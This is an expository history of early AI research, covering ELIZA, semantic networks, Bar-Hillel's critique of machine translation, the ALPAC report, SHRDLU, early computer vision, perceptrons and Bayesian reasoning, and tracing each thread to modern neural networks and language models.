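Jeff Shrager and an MIT archivist found the original ELIZA program in 2021, on a printout among Weizenbaum's papers. Until then, most people had known ELIZA only from copies. Weizenbaum had written it in a language called MAD, using his own list-processing package, which descended from IPL. But soon after the 1966 article, Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the firm BBN, wrote a copy in LISP. It spread over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, so for about fifty years computer scientists believed that ELIZA was a LISP program.

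The restored program first held a conversation on 21 December 2024, on a simulated IBM 7094. With the 1966 script, it reproduced the published conversation except in two places, where the script used features that this version lacked. It also crashed when the user typed a number, as in "you are 999 today", because it treated the number as an address in memory.

ELIZA's code contained a complete teaching mode that Weizenbaum had mentioned only in passing. A user could type a plus sign, add or change rules, and then return to the conversation. Because users could teach the program, Weizenbaum named it after the flower seller in Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady. But a person had to write each new rule, so the program did not learn from its conversations.

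Many people credited ELIZA with more understanding than it had. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Shrager, in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), argues that Weizenbaum wanted to study this confusion but ended up spreading it, because AI researchers took up the LISP copy as an AI program. In a follow-up article, *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum maintained that absolute understanding is impossible for people and machines alike, and that how much is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. By that standard ELIZA could do well as long as the user did most of the talking, while STUDENT had a harder task because its answers could be wrong.

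### Storing what words mean

Neither program contained much about the meanings of words. Bertram Raphael, who later worked on A*, tried to supply some in SIR (Semantic Information Retrieval), which he wrote for his MIT doctorate in 1964. SIR accepted a small set of fixed sentence forms and stored what it found in property lists. A property list is a list attached to a word that names some of its relations to other words. After a few sentences about John, boys, hands and fingers, the store would contain entries like these (with simplified labels):

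| Word | Relation | Linked word |
|---|---|---|
| JOHN | member of | BOY |
| BOY | subset of | PERSON |
| PERSON | has as part | HAND (2) |
| HAND | has as part | FINGER (5) |

If the user then asks how many fingers John has, no entry contains the answer, so SIR has to work it out. John is a member of the set of boys, and all boys are persons, so what is true of every person is true of John. Each person has two hands and each hand has five fingers, so John has ten fingers.

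SIR had separate procedures for "member of", "subset of" and "part of", and these had to work together. To count John's fingers, the program had to go from John to a set he belonged to, from that set to a larger one, and then to parts. Every new relation meant writing more procedures and checking how they affected the old ones. Raphael recognised this problem and sketched a more uniform version based on logic.

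In the mid-1960s, M. Ross Quillian, a doctoral student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, built a larger structure that he called semantic memory. He took definitions from a dictionary and coded them by hand as a network. Each word had a node, and its definition consisted of links to the nodes of other words, which had definitions of their own. The meaning of a word was everything the program could reach from its node.

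To compare two words, the program started from both and worked outward one link at a time, marking each node it reached with the starting word. When it reached a node already marked with the other word, it had found a path between the two. For "cry" and "comfort", the paths met at "sad". The program then put the paths into rough English, saying that crying is making a sad sound and that comforting can be making something less sad.

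Searching from both words at once greatly reduces the number of nodes the program has to visit. If every node has ten links and the shortest path between two words is six links long, a search from one word may have to visit about a million nodes at the sixth step. Searches from both words need only three steps each, and together they visit about 2,000 nodes at the third step.

But a path shows only that two words are somehow connected. In a network of thousands of words, almost any two would be, often through a word as general as "thing" or "make". Quillian's tests used only a few dozen definitions, so they gave little idea of how often the shortest path would be the relevant one.

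The links were also loosely defined. "Fido is a dog" makes Fido a member of a set, while "a dog is an animal" puts one set inside another. SIR kept these apart, but many later networks used a single "is a" link for both. A program that follows such links without distinguishing their meanings will derive "Fido is a species" from "Fido is a dog" and "the dog is a species". "Part of" links can cause similar errors. A violinist's arm is part of the violinist, and the violinist is part of an orchestra, but the arm is not part of the orchestra.

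In *What's in a Link* (1975), William Woods, a computer scientist at BBN, made the general complaint that researchers often did not specify what the links in their networks meant. A link from "telephone" to "black" might state that telephones are black, or it might only define the phrase "black telephone". The diagram looks the same either way, and the meaning depends on what the program does when it reaches the link. First-order logic makes such distinctions explicit with "for all" and "there exists", so a network with well-defined links is much the same as a set of logical sentences in a form that is convenient to search.

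### Translation and the box in the pen

Programs that translated between languages attracted far more money than any of these, mostly because the US government wanted to read Russian science. The idea went back to a 1949 memorandum that the mathematician Warren Weaver sent to about two hundred acquaintances. Weaver suggested that a machine could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word from the words on either side of it, if it used enough of them. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated a small set of selected Russian sentences into clear English.

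Bar-Hillel, who had ridiculed McCarthy's Advice Taker, thought that the aim of translating as well as a human expert without human help was hopeless. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, rested his case on one short sentence:

The box was in the pen.

In his example, a little boy called John has been looking for his toy box and has finally found it. A "pen" can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children. Most languages have different words for the two, so a translator must choose. Anyone who knows English chooses the enclosure without noticing the problem.

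Grammar doesn't help, because "pen" is a noun in both senses and the sentence is correct with either. Wider context, which Weaver had hoped would help, doesn't help either, because nothing in the story mentions how big anything is. Readers choose the enclosure because they know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a fountain pen. No dictionary or program of the time contained this knowledge.

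Bar-Hillel also considered a simpler method that relied on related words, such as taking "pen" to mean a writing instrument whenever the word "inkstand" appears nearby. This works for "the pen was in the inkstand" but fails for "the inkstand was in the pen", which has the same words.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that somebody should give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, a requirement he called "utterly chimerical". In a sense, people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them all, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inferences at the right moment.

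This part of the argument is weaker than the example. A program can easily infer that eight is more than five, and the number of possible inferences is no obstacle if it draws only those it needs. The difficulty is choosing which inferences it needs, and this was also his main objection to McCarthy.

Bar-Hillel still wanted to use machines. He conceded that such sentences might be rare in scientific articles, and proposed that people correct the machines' output. He also warned that specialised glossaries, which give a word the meaning it usually has in a field such as chemistry, could make errors harder to spot. When a glossary gives the wrong meaning, the result may be a sentence that makes sense but is false, and because the glossary is usually right, the editor has no reason to suspect it.

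Bar-Hillel (1962) described a growing minority who thought the field had reached an impasse. Oettinger (1963), a Harvard researcher who had worked on translation, broadly agreed with the criticism.

### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the government agencies that were paying for this research. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories was chairman, and Anthony Oettinger was a member. ALPAC's 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, found that no machine had yet translated general scientific text usefully without human editing, and that none was likely to do so soon.

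The committee printed samples of four systems' translations of the same Russian article about space biology. One listed "onion/bow" among the plants, because the Russian word *luk* means both. Another turned "cells of different tissues" into "cages of different fabrics", and a third called guinea pigs "maritime piglets". Some of these word choices depend only on the subject, so a biology glossary would have corrected them, but it would not have resolved the kind of ambiguity in Bar-Hillel's example.

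The committee also cited a study that measured how well people could read machine translations. Compared with readers of human translations, readers of physics texts did as follows:

| | Unedited machine output | Edited machine output |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% lower | 3% lower |
| Speed | 21% slower | 11% slower |
| Comprehension | 29% lower | 13% lower |

Human editing corrected many of the errors in machine translations but eliminated most of the savings. The Air Force paid $36 per thousand Russian words for edited machine translation, while outside translators charged $33. The edited translations took 109 days on average, while a government service that used human translators promised 50 pages in 15 days. There was no shortage of translators, as the same service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

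The committee was more impressed by a German military agency that used a computer only to print a glossary of the technical terms in each document. Translators without the glossary took 66 per cent longer on average, and those who had it made a third fewer errors. The committee recommended support for translation aids of this kind and for basic research on language.

In *ALPAC* (1996), a history of the affair, the British specialist John Hutchins says that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years. He agrees that the translations were poor and the committee's doubts were justified, but he finds several faults in its work. It considered only the needs of American officials and scientists who read Russian. It also compared the samples with the more readable output of the 1954 demonstration, although the researchers had built that program for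 a limited set of sentences. In an experiment on editing machine output, eight translators found it harder than ordinary translation, eight easier and six about the same, but the main text quoted at length one translator who disliked it.

Hutchins also thinks that people exaggerate the report's effect. The Georgetown project had received no money since 1963, and groups in Texas and Michigan continued into the 1970s. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science* soon after the report came out, noted that the sponsors had been losing confidence and cutting funds for four or five years. The committee seems to have confirmed a decision its sponsors were already making. The committee also put the total spent at $20 million, but Hutchins estimates that only $12 million or $13 million went to translation research.

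### SHRDLU

Terry Winograd avoided the problem of missing knowledge by choosing a world for which he could give a program all the relevant knowledge. Between 1968 and 1970, as a doctoral student at MIT, he wrote SHRDLU, which conversed about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. It carried out instructions with a simulated robot arm shown on a screen.

STUDENT had turned sentences into equations. SHRDLU turned them into small programs. The phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid", for example, became a procedure with these steps:

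1. Find a block.
2. Check that it is red.
3. Check that its sides are equal.
4. Find a pyramid.
5. Check that the block supports the pyramid. If any check fails, go back and try another object.

Running this procedure on the list of objects finds what the phrase refers to. The program could therefore use meaning to settle questions of grammar partway through a sentence. For example, the command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that the pyramid on the block should go into the box, or that the pyramid should go onto the block that is in the box.

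Given the command "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", SHRDLU's grammar first put together the phrase "the blue pyramid on the block", and the program looked for such a pyramid. If it found one, it kept that reading and took "in the box" as the destination. If not, the grammar went back, ended the phrase after "pyramid" and tried "the block in the box" as the destination.

To carry out a command such as putting a pyramid on a block, SHRDLU had to grasp the pyramid with its arm and find free space on top of the block. If there was none, clearing the block became a subgoal, much as in GPS. SHRDLU recorded its goals, so when a user asked why it had moved something, it could name the goal that had required the move. It also kept track of recently mentioned objects, which let it work out what "it" referred to. When several objects fitted a phrase such as "the pyramid", it asked which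 one the user meant.

No earlier program had connected grammar, meaning and action so closely, and the published dialogue is still impressive. However, it was a single dialogue that Winograd had chosen himself, so it did not show how well the program would handle other people's sentences.

SHRDLU's method depended heavily on its world of blocks. Its list of objects was complete, so it could reject a reading that no object fitted. In an ordinary house, a blue cup may exist even though it is missing from the program's list. The words "red", "on" and "support" each had only one use in the blocks world, so SHRDLU could define them exactly and did not have to handle phrases such as "on holiday". It could answer "why" questions from its record of goals because only its own arm moved anything. Winograd's grammar covered a fair amount of English and could have worked on other subjects, but almost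 every word would have needed new procedures for its meaning.

Winograd later gave up this approach. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that the meaning of ordinary language depends on a background that nobody can spell out completely.

### Why ordinary sentences were so hard

Programs had difficulty with English partly because ambiguities multiply. If ten words in a sentence have two meanings each, there are 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. Bar-Hillel estimated that a 20-word Russian sentence had a few tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If the context settled 16 of the words and left four with three renderings each, only 3^4, or 81, would remain.

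A program that does four fifths of the work looks nearly finished, and Bar-Hillel thought this had misled many researchers. He called the mistake a case of the "80% fallacy". The last fifth takes many times as much effort as the first four fifths, because the easy methods have already dealt with everything they can.

Sentence structure multiplies too. In "she saw the man with the telescope", either she or the man has the telescope. With "in the park" added there are five possible structures, and each further phrase of this kind increases the number sharply:

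| Phrases after "the man" | Possible structures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 42 |
| 5 | 132 |

People rarely notice more than one of the possible grammatical structures of a sentence. According to ALPAC, most linguists in the mid-1950s still believed that ordinary sentences were usually grammatically unambiguous. They changed their minds when computers began to parse such sentences and printed every structure the grammar allowed.

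A second cause was that speakers leave out whatever they expect the listener to know. Bar-Hillel's story does not give the size of a playpen, and the question about fathoms given to STUDENT did not include the fact that a foot is 12 inches. A programmer can guess and store most of the facts missing from algebra problems, since problems about distance, money and age use the same few. The facts missing from newspaper articles do not come from such a small set.

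Stored facts also have exceptions. To handle the box and the pen, a programmer might add the rule that anything in a container is smaller than the container. But flowers stick out of the vase they are in, and a ladder can be in a car with its end out of the window. Bar-Hillel pointed out that his sentence could come from a fairy tale or a dream, in which case the box might be in a writing pen. Each exception needs its own rule, and those rules have exceptions too. McCarthy met the same difficulty with birds that can't fly, but in a conversation it may arise with every word.

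These difficulties also make each other worse. A program needs background knowledge to choose among thousands of readings, but it has to identify a sentence's rough topic before it can select the relevant knowledge. SHRDLU avoided this problem because it held so little knowledge that it could check every reading against all of it.

### Learning from text

In the late 1980s, a group at IBM led by Frederick Jelinek and Peter Brown stopped writing rules for translation and estimated probabilities instead. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. For a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

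P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor is the probability that e would occur in English, which the program estimated from English text. The second is the probability that f would be its French translation, which it estimated from the paired sentences. If a French word usually had one translation but a different one next to certain other words, the counts could reflect this without anyone having to list the exceptions.

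This method could produce a reasonable guess for almost any sentence, but its results were never certain. Google's translation service used a statistical method of this kind from 2006. But counts of short word sequences contain little information about the relative sizes of boxes and pens, and they often miss connections between distant parts of a sentence.

Neural networks replaced these counts in the following decade. They represent each word as a long list of numbers and adjust those numbers according to the surrounding words and their order, so they can distinguish "the inkstand was in the pen" from "the pen was in the inkstand". Large language models learn their connection strengths by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text. To predict well, a model has to capture many patterns in which things fit inside which others, even if no single sentence states them.

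Weaver's idea that enough context would settle the meaning of a word has therefore worked much better than Bar-Hillel expected, though it took billions of other sentences as well as the surrounding page. As Bar-Hillel predicted, nobody wrote the encyclopedia by hand, but programs can now choose the right meaning of "pen", which he said no "existing or imaginable program" could do.

One test of this ability is named after Winograd, who had discussed a sentence in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators instead of the councillors, though the grammar stays the same. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made up of such pairs of sentences, hoping that only a program with common sense could pass it. By 2019 several language models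 were getting more than 90 per cent right, as Vid Kocijan and colleagues recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. This was weaker evidence of common sense than Levesque had hoped for, because a model can sometimes choose correctly just from which words tend to occur together.

Harder problems allow fewer such shortcuts. The language models that solved the 2025 Olympiad's geometry problem from its English text also solved four of the other five problems, whereas a person had to reword most of the school algebra problems given to STUDENT.

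## Programs that interpret images

STUDENT and SHRDLU received typed words, which are already symbols. A program connected to a camera instead receives a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness at one point. The methods of the 1960s needed symbols such as "block" and "edge", so researchers had to write programs to convert the numbers into symbols.

Suppose a small picture shows a dark table on the left and a pale block on the right. Then someone steps in front of the lamp, and a shadow that halves the brightness falls across one corner of the block:

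| Row | Without the shadow | With the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 2 8 8 8 8 | 2 2 8 8 8 8 |
| 2 | 2 2 8 8 8 8 | 2 2 8 8 8 4 |
| 3 | 2 2 8 8 8 8 | 2 2 8 8 4 4 |
| 4 | 2 2 8 8 8 8 | 2 2 8 4 4 4 |

Six of the block's sixteen numbers have changed, but the block is the same. A program that compared the picture with a stored one, number by number, would find a poor match. The match would also be poor if the block moved slightly or the camera turned.

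### Roberts's program

Lawrence Roberts, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote what was probably the first program to identify solid objects in photographs and work out their positions. Roberts (1963), in *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids*, avoided comparing brightness values directly by first turning the photograph into a line drawing. The program's only models were a cube, a wedge and a six-sided prism, but it could stretch, turn and move them, so the cube could stand for any brick. It worked roughly like this:

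1. Find edges. The program takes each square of four neighbouring points, with brightnesses a and b above c and d, and compares them diagonally. The strength of the edge is √((a − d)² + (b − c)²).
2. Fit lines. It joins the points with high values into short segments and the segments into longer lines.
3. Choose a model. It looks for regions with three, four or six sides and compares the way they join with the way the faces of each model join. Stretching a brick or turning it a little does not change this pattern, so the program needs to consider only a few typical views.
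4. Test the model. It pairs corners in the drawing with corners of the model and calculates the transformation that takes one set to the other. This needs at least four pairs. If there are more, the program finds the best fit, and rejects the model if the remaining error is too large.
5. Recover the position. The transformation combines the unknown placing of the object with the known effect of the camera, so the program can work out the first from the second. The distance is still open, because a small block nearby looks like a large one far away. The program settles it by assuming that the object rests on the ground.
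6. Remove the lines that the model accounts for, and start again with the rest. In this way the program can describe an object as several simple ones stuck together.

Mackworth (1976), in *Model-driven interpretation in intelligent vision systems*, credited Roberts with the approach that still dominated the field: find clues, form a hypothesis, test it and draw the consequences. Steps 3 to 6 were strong because exact geometry connects a solid with its picture.

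The first step was much weaker. In the grid above, the formula gives about 8.5 on the boundary between table and block, and 4 along the edge of the shadow. Ignoring everything below 5 would remove the shadow, but it would also remove a vertical edge between two faces of a block with brightnesses of 8 and 6, which scores only 2.8. No single threshold keeps this edge and removes the shadow. Roberts's photographs were simple enough for the method to work.

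### SEE

Adolfo Guzmán, one of Minsky's students at MIT, started from a finished line drawing. His program SEE, which Guzman-Arenas (1968), in *Computer Recognition of Three-Dimensional Objects in a Visual Scene*, describes, decided which regions of the drawing belonged to the same object. It did not have stored models of bricks or wedges. It relied on the junctions where lines meet:

| Junction | Shape | Usual evidence |
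|---|---|---|
| FORK | Three lines spread out like a Y | Links all three regions to each other |
| ARROW | Three lines, with two barbs and a shaft between them | Links the regions on either side of the shaft |
| T | A line ends against a straight one | No link, unless a matching T shows where the line comes out again |
| L | Two lines | No link |

When a cube's top, left and right faces are visible, its three inner edges meet at a FORK in the middle, and each runs out to an ARROW on the outline. The FORK links each pair of faces once, and the ARROW at the end of their shared edge links them again. SEE merges regions that have two strong links between them, so it groups the three faces into one object.

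If a second cube in front hides the bottom corner of the first, the first cube loses the ARROW there, which leaves only one link between its left and right faces. But the top face still has two links to each of them, so all three stay together. The edges that disappear behind the front cube end in Ts, which add no links between the cubes, and SEE correctly finds two objects. SEE generally requires two pieces of evidence to merge regions, so one misplaced link is not enough to join the cubes.

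A missing line could cause a worse error. Suppose the left and right faces of a cube are equally bright, so the drawing lacks the edge between them. The two faces become one region, and the FORK becomes an L. The ARROWs at the ends of the two remaining inner edges should still link this region to the top, but SEE cancelled a link across any line whose other end was part of an L, since such lines usually lie on an object's outline. Under the rules as Mackworth summarises them, SEE therefore loses both links and splits the cube into two objects. Guzmán did add rules for repairing some drawings with missing lines.

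SEE handled some very cluttered drawings but made mistakes on perfect ones. It tended to report a hole in an object as a separate object. It separated one row of blocks correctly, but when another block was added at the end, it missed one of the cubes in the middle. Guzmán kept adding rules as such cases turned up. Mackworth thought this pointed to a basic flaw, because SEE went from the shape of a junction to a conclusion about whole objects without first working out what each line depicted.

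### Labelling the lines

In 1971 David Huffman in the United States and Max Clowes in Britain independently found a more systematic method. They considered solids with flat faces, with three faces at each corner, and gave every line one of four labels. One label marks a convex edge, like the outer edge of a box, and another marks a concave edge, like the line where a wall meets the floor. The other two mark an edge that hides whatever is behind it, and show which side the nearer surface is on.

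Three lines with four possible labels each allow 4³ = 64 combinations, but only five of these can occur at a FORK and only three at an ARROW. An L has 16 combinations, of which six are possible. A line must also have the same label at both ends. For the nine lines of a cube there are 4⁹, or 262,144, labellings, but if the cube is floating in the air, the solution follows in two steps:

1. The outline separates the cube from the background, so the barbs of each ARROW are hiding edges. The only permitted ARROW with such barbs has a convex shaft.
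2. The three shafts are the lines of the FORK, so all of its lines are convex, which is one of the five possibilities.

The labelling method also explains why SEE worked as well as it did. If every object is convex, SEE's links fall exactly on the convex edges, which join faces of the same object. Holes have concave edges, for which SEE's rules were wrong. The labelling method can also reject some drawings of impossible objects, which SEE would divide up as usual. The method accepts others, including Lionel and Roger Penrose's impossible triangle, because it never checks that the surfaces are flat.

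David Waltz at MIT extended the method in 1972 to cracks, shadows and more kinds of corner. This raised the number of labels from four to 53 and gave a catalogue of 3,256 corners, with up to 826 for one type of junction. Before trying combinations, Waltz's program compared the lists of possible corners at neighbouring junctions and deleted any corner that had no compatible partner. Each deletion could rule out corners further on, so the program rechecked those too. Usually few enough possibilities remained to search easily.

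Using more labels added possibilities to the search, but the extra detail also ruled more of them out. Programs for timetabling and similar problems still use this kind of filtering. For interpreting images, however, the method needed a nearly perfect line drawing, which cameras did not supply.

### The Summer Vision Project

In 1966, a laboratory at MIT tried to build a system that interpreted camera images. *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), dated 7 July, describes Seymour Papert's plan to use the laboratory's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". The system was to divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", and then name the objects. By the end of July, it was to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, with a single colour or texture on each face and an even background. In August, it was to move on to cigarette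 packets with writing on them, and then to tools and cups.

More than three years later, the laboratory had connected a series of programs, from one that found regions in a camera picture, through SEE, to one by Patrick Winston that recognised wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks. In *1968–1969 Progress Report*, which also covers work up to February 1970, Minsky and Papert (1969) still called finding the edges "a problem". Another student was working on a bowl of fruit. Winston's program did not recognise cups or tools, which had been the target for August 1966.

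The timetable was far too optimistic, and people often cite the project as the classic example of overconfidence in AI. But the memo was an internal plan for dividing up summer work, and it did not promise to solve vision. The project also started research at MIT that continued for decades.

### Why early mistakes ruined the result

Most systems had worked in stages, first cleaning up the picture, then finding edges, grouping them into objects, and identifying the objects. Minsky and Papert concluded that this plan did not work in practice. Each stage treated the previous stage's output as correct, and the mistakes added up to "chaotic over-all results".

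Small independent errors in finding edges add up, as they do in a long chain of reasoning. A program with a 95 per cent chance of finding each edge will find all 27 visible edges of three separate cubes only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, SEE gets a drawing with at least one gap and cannot check it against the photograph.

Edges in real scenes were harder to find, even when the researchers set up the scene themselves with plain objects and a single lamp. Arnold Griffith, a student in the group, measured the brightness of three white cubes against a dark background along lines of 1,000 points. The measurements showed the outer edges clearly, but also a shadow with a blurred boundary, a reflection of one cube in the top of another, and a spot of dirt on a corner. Some inner edges produced only a thin highlight that a coarser scan would easily miss.

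To decide which marks in an image are edges, a program needs some idea of what is in the picture, but it needs the edges to find that out. Minsky and Papert proposed letting the later stages of the program direct the earlier ones to re-examine parts of the image. If part of the drawing looked like a block with a line missing, the program could predict where the line should be and examine those points more closely, checking perhaps tens of lines instead of thousands. Griffith had a working system of this kind that recovered many faint edges, but it could predict them only because people had specified that the scene contained blocks. SRI made the task easier for its robot Shakey by choosing the paint and lighting. SHRDLU needed no camera because its blocks existed only inside the computer.

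### Chairs and faces

Unlike a brick, a chair has no exact definition in terms of faces and corners. A rule requiring a seat, a back and four legs would miss chairs that have a single central leg or hang from the ceiling, and it could miss a chair behind a desk with only its back visible. Defining a chair as something made for sitting on is closer, but it doesn't specify which numbers in the grid a program should look for. The program would also need rules for "leg" and "seat", which would run into the same trouble with shadows and hidden parts.

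Faces differ little in shape, and people tell them apart by small differences that they can't describe. In the early 1960s Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues in California built a system that compared photographs of faces by 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth. A person first had to mark the corners of the eyes and other points on every photograph, at about 40 photographs an hour, and the computer only calculated and compared the distances.

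DENDRAL's chemists had slowly managed to put much of their knowledge into rules, but researchers working on vision had no comparable experts to interview. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, remarked that people "can tell us very little about how the visual system works", although everyone with sight is an expert at using it. They expected that better concepts would eventually make it possible to describe the process. The alternative was to have a machine learn from examples, so that nobody had to describe it.

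### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, started work in 1957 on a machine called the perceptron. It had a grid of light sensors connected to a layer of simple units, each of which responded to some pattern of light. An output unit multiplied each response by a weight and added the results. It output 1 if the sum was above a threshold and 0 if not.

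Training changed only the weights and the threshold. If t is the correct answer and y the machine's answer, the rule in its simplest form is

new w = old w + (t − y) × x

for each weight, while the threshold moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Nothing changes when the answer is right. Suppose three units have weights of 1, −2 and 1, the threshold is 0, and the first two units are active. The sum is −1, so the machine answers 0. If the correct answer is 1, the weights become 2, −1 and 1 and the threshold becomes −1. The sum for the same picture is now 1, which is above the threshold.

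Rosenblatt and others proved that if some set of weights gives the right answer for all the training examples, the perceptron learning rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections. In 1958 a perceptron simulated on an IBM 704 learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about 50 trials. The Mark I, a machine with 400 light sensors and small electric motors that adjusted its weights, learned to recognise simple shapes and letters. Newspapers reported hopes for machines that would walk, talk and be conscious.

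### What Minsky and Papert proved

The theorem about learning applies only when suitable weights exist. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert investigated which tasks have no such weights. One is telling whether a figure is all in one piece.

Draw three long horizontal lines, one above another. At each end, add a short stroke that joins the middle line either to the top line or to the bottom one. This gives four figures:

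| Left stroke joins the middle to | Right stroke joins the middle to | All in one piece? |
|---|---|---|
| top | top | No |
| bottom | top | Yes |
| top | bottom | Yes |
| bottom | bottom | No |

Suppose each unit receives input from only a small part of the picture, so that no unit covers both ends. The sum for the first figure must not exceed the threshold, but moving either the left or the right stroke down alone must raise the sum above it. No unit is affected by both changes, so making both adds the two increases. The sum for the last figure is therefore also above the threshold, and whatever the weights, the machine wrongly classifies the figure as being in one piece.

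Minsky and Papert also proved that a perceptron can decide whether the number of lit points in a picture is odd only if at least one of its units is connected to every point. A conventional program can do this easily by counting, and it can just as easily check whether a figure is all in one piece by following the lines.

These proofs are correct, but they concern machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. A network with more layers can combine evidence from the two ends if the weights in the middle are set suitably. In 1969 there was no well-known and reliable way to train those weights. Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected the extension to several layers to be "sterile", but called this an intuitive judgement that others should test.

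Many people later blamed Minsky and Papert's book for turning AI away from learning for more than a decade. It certainly discouraged some researchers, and its remark about further layers went beyond what they had proved. But funding for perceptron research had begun to shrink several years earlier, after results fell well short of the publicity. Minsky and Papert argued in a 1988 edition that progress had already stalled for lack of theory. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who studied the dispute in the 1990s, thought that people had read the proofs as a verdict on all neural networks partly because symbolic AI was by then well established and controlled much of the funding. The book probably hastened a decline that was already under way. Without it, researchers would still have lacked a good training method, fast computers and large collections of labelled pictures.

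In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a training method that calculates how much each weight in every layer of a neural network contributes to the error and adjusts it accordingly. By the end of the decade Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories had used it to read handwritten postal codes.

### Networks trained on photographs

The labelled pictures came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues assembled from the internet. Its annual competition gave entrants about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2012 a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton failed to include the right category among its five guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test pictures. The next best entry failed on 26.2 per cent. Within a few years nearly everyone in the field had switched to neural networks.

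The network had eight layers of weights, with about 60 million weights. Many of the units in its first layer had learned to respond to edges, the step that Roberts had programmed by hand, but the later layers did not receive a finished line drawing. Training adjusted all the layers together, so a weak response to a faint edge could still affect the result if other parts of the picture supported it. The training pictures included chairs in all sorts of light, and the weights came to reflect what those pictures had in common, without anyone writing a rule for shadows or chairs.

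Neural networks now do the tasks described in this section on ordinary photographs. SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, outlines every object in a picture that fits a short description such as "yellow school bus". VGGT, published the same year by researchers at Oxford and Meta, estimates the camera's position and the distance to each visible point from one or more photographs, usually within seconds. Roberts's program needed scenes of blocks on a flat surface to make such estimates. General-purpose AI models also answer questions about photographs in plain English.

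Vision language models can still report what is usual instead of what is in the picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues tested leading models on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a dog with five legs or a sports shoe with four stripes instead of three. The models counted correctly in only about 17 per cent of cases, although they were almost perfect on the unaltered versions. Instructing them to check their answers barely helped. The models dated from the first half of 2025, and stronger ones have since been released. The tested models' mistake was the reverse of SEE's. SEE relied entirely on the lines in the picture and had no knowledge of dogs or shoes, whereas these models' knowledge of both overrode what the picture showed.

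## Reasoning under uncertainty

When Roberts's vision program found a sharp change in brightness, the change might mark the edge of a block or only a shadow. Most symbolic programs of the 1960s had no way to represent such inconclusive evidence. They either stored a sentence or did not, and their rules of inference treated every stored sentence as true.

### What a positive test means

Suppose 1 per cent of people have a certain disease. A test detects 90 per cent of cases, but it also gives a positive result in 9 per cent of healthy people. For 10,000 people, the numbers are:

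| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 891 | 9,009 | 9,900 |
| Total | 981 | 9,019 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 981 people with a positive result have the disease, or about 9 per cent. A program with the rule "if the test is positive, the patient has the disease" would be wrong about ten times out of eleven for these people. The reverse rule, "if the patient has the disease, the test is positive", is right 90 per cent of the time, but a doctor has to reason from the test result to the disease.

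Bayes's rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the correct way to do this:

P(disease | positive) = P(positive | disease) × P(disease) / P(positive)

The vertical bar means "given". Here the rule gives 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.0981, or about 0.09. The result is low because healthy people far outnumber sick people, so even a small error rate among the healthy produces most of the positive results.

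The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. Before the test, the odds of disease are 1 to 99. A positive result is ten times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one, so it raises the odds to 10 to 99. If the tests make their mistakes independently, a second positive result raises the odds to 100 to 99, a probability of about 50 per cent, and a third raises the probability to about 91 per cent.

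True-or-false rules cannot add up evidence like this. The program concludes that the patient is ill after the first positive result, so a second makes no difference. A programmer could change the rule to require two positive results, but it would still be wrong about half the time, and the program would then ignore a single positive result. Default reasoning lets a program withdraw the conclusion that Tweety can fly when it is told that Tweety is a penguin, but it does not represent degrees of belief either.

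The degree of certainty matters because different actions need different amounts of evidence. A 9 per cent chance of a serious disease justifies another blood test but usually not a major operation.

### Chains of uncertain rules

If five chained rules are each right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five steps are right is

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

or 59 per cent. The conclusion might still be true for some other reason, but the argument for it is not much better than the toss of a coin. A program using detachment would hold the fifth conclusion as firmly as the first premise.

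Chaining can produce worse errors when the rules are related. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, illustrated this with two rules. If the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet. If the grass is wet, it has probably rained. Both rules may be reasonable, but together they lead from "the sprinkler was on" to "it has probably rained", which is absurd. Wet grass is evidence of rain only as long as nothing else explains it. Detachment ignores such explanations because it draws the same conclusion from a premise regardless of how the program arrived at that premise or what other information it has.

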